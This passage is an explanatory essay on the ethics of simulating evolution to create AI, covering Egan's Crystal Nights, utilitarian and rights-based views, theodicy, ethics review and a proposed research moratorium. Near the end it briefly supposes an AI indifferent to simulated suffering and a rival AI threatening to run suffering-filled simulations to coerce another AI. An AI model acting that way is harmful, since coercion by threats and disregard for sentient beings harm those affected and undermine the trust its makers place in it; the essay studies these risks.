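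A researcher could also measure each step separately. Suppose evolution has to pass two improbable steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. A whole rerun would succeed one time in a million, so getting 100 successes would take 100 million reruns on average. The researcher could instead make 100,000 attempts at the first step, save a world that passed it, and make 100,000 attempts at the second step from there. These 200,000 shorter runs would estimate the overall chance almost as well. This works only if the saved world is typical of those that pass the first step, so a careful researcher would use several saved worlds.

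Predicting what aliens want is harder without simulating minds. What a species wants might depend on details such as whether it hunted in groups or how long its young needed care, and the species whose minds mattered most to the prediction would be intelligent and social. A superintelligence might be able to predict their behaviour from theory. If it couldn't, it would have to simulate these species, which are also the most likely to suffer, though it could leave out most others.

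An AI that is indifferent to suffering would still have other uses for its computing power, so it would probably simplify the simulation where that saves computation, such as by replacing the worms with an equation. It probably wouldn't bother with changes that only spare the animals, such as deleting a hare just before a fox kills it.

### Egan's argument

With its unstated premises filled in, Egan's argument against evolving minds runs:

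1. Evolving intelligent life from micro-organisms in a computer would make billions of sentient creatures struggle, suffer and die.
2. The fact that our own ancestors suffered in this way doesn't give anyone the right to inflict it on others.
3. Nothing else gives anyone that right.
4. Inflicting suffering on that scale without a right to do so is terribly wrong.

Egan concludes that evolving intelligent life in this way is terribly wrong, and that the resulting AI would have every right to despise its creators.

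The first premise requires that simulated animals can suffer, which depends on unsettled theories of consciousness. Readers of *Crystal Nights* raised a narrower doubt in *BSFA nominee*, a discussion in Vector, the journal of the British Science Fiction Association. One of them argued that pain and pleasure exist because a slug can't look up how well it is doing, and that a computer program needs neither because it can read its own score. Others replied that the creatures in the story have bodies and survive or die by the physics of their world, not by a score.

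The objection has some force against a search in which a program scores each candidate and gives it the result, but it fails against a faithful rerun of evolution. In a rerun, the only score is the number of offspring an animal eventually leaves, and a hare can't use that number to decide whether to flee. It needs an internal motivation to avoid danger now, though whether that motivation has to be painful is an open question.

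The second premise is hard to deny. Earthquakes have killed millions of people, and nobody concludes that engineers may cause them. Yet people often feel that a process is acceptable because it is natural, or because it made them. Cliff appeals to this feeling when he asks Dehghani whether she is grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. Dehghani says that she is, but points out that nobody deliberately inflicted that suffering and that humans could not have existed otherwise. A programmer who starts a rerun does choose to inflict suffering, and if the aim is only to produce intelligence, there are other ways to do it.

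Her answer doesn't settle the third premise, on which the argument mostly depends. Anyone defending a rerun needs a justification other than nature's example.

### If the simulated lives are worth living

One justification is that the animals benefit. A hare that lives for several years and enjoys most of them would not have existed without the simulation, so it is hard to say the programmer has wronged it, even if a fox eventually kills it. This reasoning covers only animals whose lives are good, not a young hare that starves after a few miserable days. Natural selection produces many more short lives than long ones.

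The defender must therefore say that the good lives make up for the bad ones, which some moral views allow and others don't. The table is based on views described by Sotala and Gloor and by the Center on Long-Term Risk.

| Moral view | Can good lives in a rerun make up for bad ones? |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism: happiness and suffering count equally | Yes, if there is more happiness than suffering |
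| Prioritarianism: helping those who are worse off matters more | Perhaps, but the worst lives count for most |
| The Asymmetry: creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral | No |
| No amount of happiness outweighs torture-level suffering | No, if any animal suffers that badly |
| Animals have a right to good treatment | No |

On the first view, the answer depends on whether enjoyment exceeds suffering in nature, which nobody has measured. But even a classical utilitarian who was sure that it did would have a better option, because a programmer who can simulate a happy hare in a world with foxes can also do it without the foxes. Good lives are a reason to create happy animals, but not to create them by natural selection, which also produces many unhappy ones.

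Cliff promises Dehghani that he will keep suffering to a minimum and breed creatures that are happy to be alive and grateful to him. She suspects that he can't have both great minds and creatures that wag their tails when he scratches them. If he selects for gratitude, the creatures will also be grateful however he has treated them, so their gratitude won't show that he treated them well. The survivors' gratitude also isn't evidence that the creatures that died along the way were glad to have lived.

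He doesn't keep his promise. At first he erases ten million creatures in an instant and considers it the most painless extinction in history. Later, when the survivors fail to develop language, his team destroys their main food crops so that they will have to plan and communicate to survive. A story isn't evidence of what a real programmer would do, but a real programmer who badly wanted the result would also have a reason to be less kind whenever kindness slowed the search.

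### If the minds produced are valuable enough

A defender could instead argue that the outcome would be worth a great deal of suffering. A successful rerun would produce people, or something like them, and perhaps a civilisation with art, friendship and science. Many people similarly think human history was worth what came before it.

A classical utilitarian could justify a rerun if it brought space colonisation forward. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second colonisation is delayed. If each life lasted 80 years and was as happy as a life can be, a second's delay would mean the loss of 8 × 10^15 years of happiness. The earlier illustration put the suffering in one rerun at 3 × 10^25 weighted years, assuming that simulated animals feel what real ones do. Bringing colonisation forward by about 120 years would make up for all of that suffering,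 even if none of the simulated animals ever enjoyed anything. If only vertebrates can feel, bringing it forward by a week would be enough.

But a faithful rerun could hardly bring colonisation forward, because it takes so much energy that only a civilisation established in space could run it. Such a civilisation would already have the intelligence that the rerun was supposed to provide, and it could create new minds directly. The value of the evolved minds could therefore justify the rerun only if evolving independently gave them some special value, and if that value outweighed everything the simulated animals went through.

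The argument that the result would justify the suffering is more dangerous when applied to the smaller search that a company might afford in the 2030s. That search would cause a tiny fraction of the suffering of a full rerun, so the company could more plausibly claim that the result was worth it. The company would still have to show that ordinary training couldn't achieve the same thing.

### The parallel with God

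A theodicy is an attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. Anyone who reruns evolution takes God's place in that problem. In a review that Vector reprints, the critic Karen Burnham reads *Crystal Nights* as an answer to what sort of being would design a world like ours to achieve an evolutionary outcome. In the story, Dehghani tells Cliff that a just creator would have followed Genesis literally and never used evolution.

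Cliff replies that such a creator would have to be all-powerful as well as just. He has a point, since people excuse someone for harm he can't prevent. But a programmer can always prevent the harm by not running the simulation. Limited power would therefore excuse the programmer only if he also had a good enough reason to run it.

The usual theodicies wouldn't justify such a simulation either. Some believers say that suffering results from human free will, but animals were starving long before humans existed. Others say that hardship builds character, but an animal that dies on its second day has no time to develop any. Some theologians argue that God could make creatures with independent lives of their own only through evolution. A programmer could use this argument only if the goal were to make creatures with an evolutionary history, because people have built intelligent language models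 without rerunning evolution.

Believers also hope that God will compensate the victims in an afterlife, and programmers could try something similar with the saved minds that Bostrom suggested running again. But planning to compensate someone afterwards doesn't give people the right to injure them, and it is unclear what would compensate a fish larva that lived for an hour.

### Ethics review

Bostrom thought that no ethics board would approve nature's methods, but at present no board would have to review a simulation that used them. European Union law, for example, requires ethical review of experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses, but doesn't mention simulated animals.

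Reviewers of animal experiments commonly apply three principles that William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine the methods so that they cause less pain. These principles would also suit a rerun, whose programmers would have to explain why equations couldn't replace the simulated worms, why they needed so many attempts, and why they couldn't remove dying animals painlessly. Few scientific questions would justify a faithful rerun under these principles.

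But reviewers would have trouble weighing the harm. Different ways of weighting animals changed the estimated total for one rerun by eight orders of magnitude, and under some theories of consciousness the total is zero. Review also works only on people who have to ask permission. Cliff pays for his processor himself, so no shareholders or directors could tell him how to use it.

### A moratorium

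In 2021 Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He wanted researchers and governments to gradually replace the ban with more precise rules during that time. He worried that people might multiply suffering on an enormous scale before they understood what they were creating. The ban would cover a rerun of evolution even if the programmers thought the simulated animals probably felt nothing, as long as they knew the animals might feel something.

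The word "knowingly" makes the ban's reach uncertain. A programmer who is convinced that no computer can feel doesn't knowingly risk anything, while someone who takes functionalism seriously might apply the ban to much of today's AI industry, which would fiercely resist it. Researchers might also need some of the forbidden experiments to find out which systems can suffer. A ban that ended in 2050 would cover the smaller search that companies may soon be able to afford, but it would probably expire before anyone could carry out a faithful rerun.

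A common objection to any ban is that less scrupulous people will ignore it. Cliff says that if he doesn't evolve an AI, someone with far worse intentions will. Dehghani asks how Cliff's project would stop that person's. Cliff answers that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. Even if that were true, it would be a reason to use the fastest method, and evolving an AI is now much slower than training one.

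A ban on faithful reruns would be fairly easy to enforce on Earth, because nobody could hide a computer that used more energy than the rest of the world. It would be much harder to enforce among civilisations spread across many stars.

### Influencing those who could run one

If a superintelligence or a spacefaring civilisation is most likely to rerun evolution, its values matter more than any present law. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends promoting moral norms against risking large-scale suffering, so that future decision-makers inherit them. It also considers work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI that shares its makers' values would rerun evolution only if they would accept it, and they might well accept it, since most people care little about the suffering of wild animals. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI programmed to care only about humans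 could be indifferent to all other creatures in its simulations.

Sotala and Gloor also propose giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goals turn out faulty. They think it would be easier to specify a goal that avoids terrible outcomes than one that captures everything people value. But they warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering, perhaps by running simulations full of it, to force the first AI to give in.

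Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. But he advises people who share his concern not to fight it, because he expects others to go ahead and probably win. He recommends a bargain in which opponents of colonisation drop their opposition and the colonisers agree to limits on suffering, including in simulations. The colonisers might give up very little, since reruns of evolution would use only a small share of the 10^85 operations available to their civilisation. The bargain would be hard to sustain, because the colonisers would have to keep their promise long after the people who asked for it had lost any power to enforce it.
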